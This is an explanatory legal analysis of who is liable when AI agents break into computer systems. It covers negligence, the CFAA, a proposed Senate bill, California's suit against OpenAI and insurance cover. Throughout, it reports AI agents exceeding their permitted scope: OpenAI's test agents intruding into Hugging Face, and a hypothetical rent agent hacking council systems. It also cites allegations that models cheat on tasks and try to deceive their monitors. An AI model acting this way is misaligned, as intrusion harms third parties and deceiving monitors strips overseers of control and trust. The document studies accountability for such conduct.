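The Law Commission of England and Wales, which advises on law reform, doubts that every gap in liability needs filling. Samiul Huq describes two of its examples. In one, a robot injures a child although its developer took every reasonable precaution, so the developer may not be negligent even if the injury was foreseeable. In the other, an AI system makes false statements to investors without any employee knowing, and the company may escape criminal liability because nobody had the required knowledge or recklessness. The Commission points out that the law already leaves nobody liable for some harms that don't involve AI. It would change the law only if a gap were unacceptable given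 the purposes of civil and criminal liability.

Weil can accept that test, because two purposes of civil liability are to compensate victims and to discourage dangerous conduct. If a careful developer were not liable when its agent broke into a hundred councils, the victims would go uncompensated and the developer would have no financial reason to run fewer agents. The argument for criminal liability is weaker, because imprisoning a careful person serves neither purpose well. The Commission also warns that making AI systems legal persons could protect the companies behind them.

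### Five layers of human choice

*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) argues that courts can identify the people responsible without deciding whether an AI system has intentions. It divides the making and use of an AI system into five layers, each containing deliberate human choices. The table applies these layers to two cases.

| Layer | The rent agent | The Hugging Face intrusion |
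|---|---|---|
| 0. What the system should optimise | The developer rewards finished tasks | OpenAI rewards success at tasks |
| 1. Training and alignment | The developer doesn't teach the agent to stop at a login page | OpenAI trains the model to persist and collaborate |
| 2. Deployment | The developer and the firm allow open web access with no password block | OpenAI removes filters and relies on isolation |
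| 3. Instructions | The manager asks for every council's figures | OpenAI sets exercises, some of them impossible |
| 4. Monitoring and correction | Nobody checks how the agent got the figures | OpenAI sees warnings and lets the tests continue |

A court would ask at each layer whose decision was involved, whether it caused foreseeable harm, and how to divide the responsibility. OpenAI made nearly all the relevant choices in the Hugging Face case, so there is little responsibility to divide. In the rent case, the developer controlled the first two layers, the firm controlled the fourth, and they shared the third. Their contract might shift the cost between them. Dickinson Wright reports that one large provider's terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. But the council never signed that contract, so it could still sue the developer.

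Hilbert is right that an unexpected output doesn't break the chain of human choices. His emphasis on intention is less helpful, because a person can choose what to reward without intending everything the reward leads to. He acknowledges that hardly anyone intends the harmful output. His framework is most useful for finding negligence, and it can't establish the intent that a hacking statute requires.

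He also accepts that existing law leaves four gaps: how to divide blame among many companies, how to prove fault inside an opaque model, how to deal with harm that appears only after release, and how to act fast enough. The Brighter Side of News' *New legal framework determines who's to blame for a rogue AI* describes some of his remedies. One is to presume that a company is at fault for foreseeable harm unless it can show that it took adequate care. For shared blame, he draws on American hazardous waste law, under which one polluter may have to pay for all the damage if nobody can divide it. Under a similar rule, the council could collect from the developer, and the developer would have to argue with the firm over its share.

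### When the law requires a guilty mind

In *AI Gone Rogue* (2026), the lawyers Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish say they think prosecutors could use the CFAA against a company whose agents break into computers. One provision covers a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and "recklessly causes damage". They argue that a company may be reckless if it turns off the safeguards of a skilled hacking model and leaves it some connection to the internet.

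However, recklessness in this provision applies to the damage, and the access must still be intentional. OpenAI told its agents to attack only their assigned targets, so a prosecutor would struggle to show that anyone at the company intended them to enter Hugging Face. Cohen and colleagues cite two cases, but neither resolves the question about access. Robert Morris was convicted after his self-replicating program spread across a network and caused damage without further direction from him, but the program's purpose was to spread to other people's computers. In the other case, a court let a claim proceed against Porsche over a remote update that damaged a car's systems, but Porsche had sent the update deliberately. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that no court has yet decided how to measure intent when an AI system carries out the intrusion.

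Calo doubts that a criminal case would succeed. In the AFP report carried by The Straits Times, he says the company would have to be at least reckless, which he describes as being "substantially certain" that the crime would occur and going ahead anyway. His standard is demanding, since recklessness often means only ignoring a known and serious risk. The warnings of May and June would help a prosecutor much more under the ordinary standard than under Calo's.

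On 1 October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, a bill that would avoid part of this problem. According to MeriTalk, it would apply parts of the CFAA to operators who knowingly run an agent that "recklessly causes" hacking damage or loss. Taken literally, this requires the operator to know he is running the agent but the agent to be reckless, so a court would have to decide whether software had ignored a risk. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* quotes a more workable description from Hawley, who says users would be liable when they "deploy the agents in a reckless way". By that standard, the rent firm's manager knowingly ran an agent, but she wasn't reckless unless she knew it might search for passwords.

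Developers would be criminally and civilly liable if they knew or had reason to know of an agent's hacking capabilities and didn't put reasonable safeguards in place. "Had reason to know" is close to the negligence standard, which is a low bar for a crime that could lead to prison. In his own account, Hawley mentions only companies that actually know what their agents can do.

Under the wider version of the bill, a prosecutor would need to prove only that the developer knew or should have known what the agent could do. Neither version requires proof that anyone intended a break-in. OpenAI could hardly deny that it knew, because it was running a test of hacking ability. The case would depend on whether its isolation and monitoring were reasonable, and it wouldn't matter whether the agents were rogue. The bill is only a proposal, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI is liable under current law.

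### What California alleges

California sued OpenAI in a San Francisco court on 16 November 2026. The state claims that OpenAI broke its Unfair Competition Law by making misleading statements about safety and allowing its agents to enter other organisations' systems without authorisation. It also claims that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance, meaning something that affects a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs the testing's social value (International Business Times UK, *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, 2026). Because the known harm was limited, the nuisance claim depends heavily on the risk to everyone else.

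Attorney General Rob Bonta argues that the intrusion was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, according to the Los Angeles Times. He also cites nearly a decade of the company's own warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Those warnings are weak evidence, since a general prediction doesn't show that a particular test was unsafe. The alerts that staff saw before the intrusion are much stronger.

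OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. This could help the company by suggesting that its safeguards met the industry's usual standard. It could also hurt, because OpenAI would struggle to call a problem unforeseeable if every major laboratory had identified it. The reply would be stronger if other laboratories had continued testing after similar warnings, but the fact that they also have difficulty training models doesn't explain why OpenAI restarted this test.

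OpenAI has admitted that its agents broke into Hugging Face and that it had reduced their safeguards. No court has ruled on the allegations that it deceived the public, broke the law and created a nuisance. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a nonprofit, had already sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law, and Florida's attorney general had sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Hugging Face said in July that it wouldn't take legal action for now.

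California wants penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If each of about 80 incidents counted as one violation by each of the two OpenAI entities named in the suit, the total would be only $400,000, although a court could count violations differently. Court orders could matter far more than these penalties. The state wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) says the suit would force the company to introduce monitoring and secure test environments.

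### Does "rogue" excuse the company?

Although Bonta dismisses talk of rogue AI, his complaint describes behaviour that many people would call rogue. It alleges that OpenAI's models "fail to follow instructions, cheat on tasks" and try to deceive their monitors, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The state uses this behaviour as evidence against the company. Nguyen and her co-authors fear that such descriptions will help the defence, but whether they do depends on the liability rule.

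| Rule | Does it help the company if the agent was rogue? |
|---|---|
| Negligence | Only if a careful company wouldn't have expected this kind of conduct, or took reasonable precautions against it |
| Product liability | Usually not: a tendency to break in could itself be the defect |
| Employer's liability, if it applied to AI | Yes, if the agent had an end of its own; no, if it used forbidden means to do its job |
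| Strict liability | No |
| The CFAA | Yes, because it suggests that nobody at the company intended the access |
| AI Agent Accountability Act (proposed) | No for a developer that knew, or had reason to know, what the agent could do and lacked reasonable safeguards |
| California's two claims | Not much, because they concern the company's own conduct and statements |
| Ramakrishnan's proposal | No: it helps the claimant reach a jury |

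The excuse therefore works best where the law requires intent. In a negligence case, calling the agent "rogue" may persuade a jury that the event was strange and new, but this should become less convincing over time. Each time a developer publishes a test in which its agents went beyond their instructions, it will find it harder to claim that it couldn't have expected the next case.

Dickinson Wright goes further and says that a company can't blame its agent at all, because a computer program is legally a tool of the person who uses it. In 2024, for example, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada to what its chatbot had told a customer. This reasoning works well for promises and purchases that a company makes through its software, but less well for a break-in, because a tool's owner isn't automatically liable for everything that happens with it. The council would still need to show fault or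 rely on a rule that doesn't require it.

A victim also has to know whom to sue. Hugging Face couldn't identify its attackers until OpenAI came forward. Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* describes a proposal to classify AI systems the way medieval English law classified animals, by how dangerous they were and whether they had an owner. An owner was responsible for a dangerous dog, but a wolf belonged to nobody. An escaped agent that nobody could trace to a developer would in effect be a wolf, and its victim would have no one to sue under any of these rules.

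### Would insurance pay?

The council might get its money sooner from its own insurer. *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), an analysis by the British law firm Stewarts, explains that typical cyber policies cover unauthorised access whoever or whatever is responsible. Many exclude attacks by states, but exclusions for AI aren't yet common. Such a policy should therefore cover the council's costs whether the break-in was an accident, misuse or the work of a rogue agent.

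The company that ran the agent is in a weaker position. Its cyber policy may cover harm to outsiders only if the harm came from a "system failure" as the policy defines it, and an agent that skilfully breaks into another organisation may not have failed in that sense. A policy for professional errors generally requires a wrongful act, so it isn't enough for the agent to have gone rogue. Somebody must at least allege that the company did something it shouldn't have done or failed to take a reasonable precaution.

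A general liability policy may cover claims from strangers such as the council, depending on the legal basis of the claim. However, some insurers have begun adding broad AI exclusions to these policies. Stewarts warns that a loosely worded exclusion could apply whenever AI played any part in the loss, even if the policy would otherwise cover the main cause.

Many policies also exclude harm that the policyholder causes intentionally. An insurer might argue that the agent chose to break in and that its choice counts as the company's. Stewarts thinks policyholders should answer that intent is a state of a human mind, so a company doesn't intend what its agent does without permission. Here, calling the agent "rogue" helps the company keep its cover. It may also help the victim, who is more likely to be compensated if an insurer is paying.

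The insurer's payout can depend as much on the number of events as on their cause. Suppose the rent agent breaks into 40 councils, each council loses £20,000, and the firm must pay the first £25,000 of every event under its policy (the figures are again invented). If each break-in is a separate event, the insurer pays nothing. If all 40 are one event with a single cause, the insurer pays £775,000, provided the policy's limit is high enough.

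An insurance policy that covers only wrongful acts may do little harm today when nobody made an error, because a negligence claim should fail as well. Under strict liability, a careful developer would owe compensation without having done anything wrong, and such a policy might not pay. Weil's proposal would therefore need policies that cover what an agent does whether or not its developer was at fault, and insurers would find these hard to price. The panel that Keith reports on discussed a scheme modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, which governs insurance and liability for American nuclear power. Experts there noted that AI is changing quickly and that different companies' systems may share the same weaknesses, so one flaw could lead to claims against many insured companies at once.
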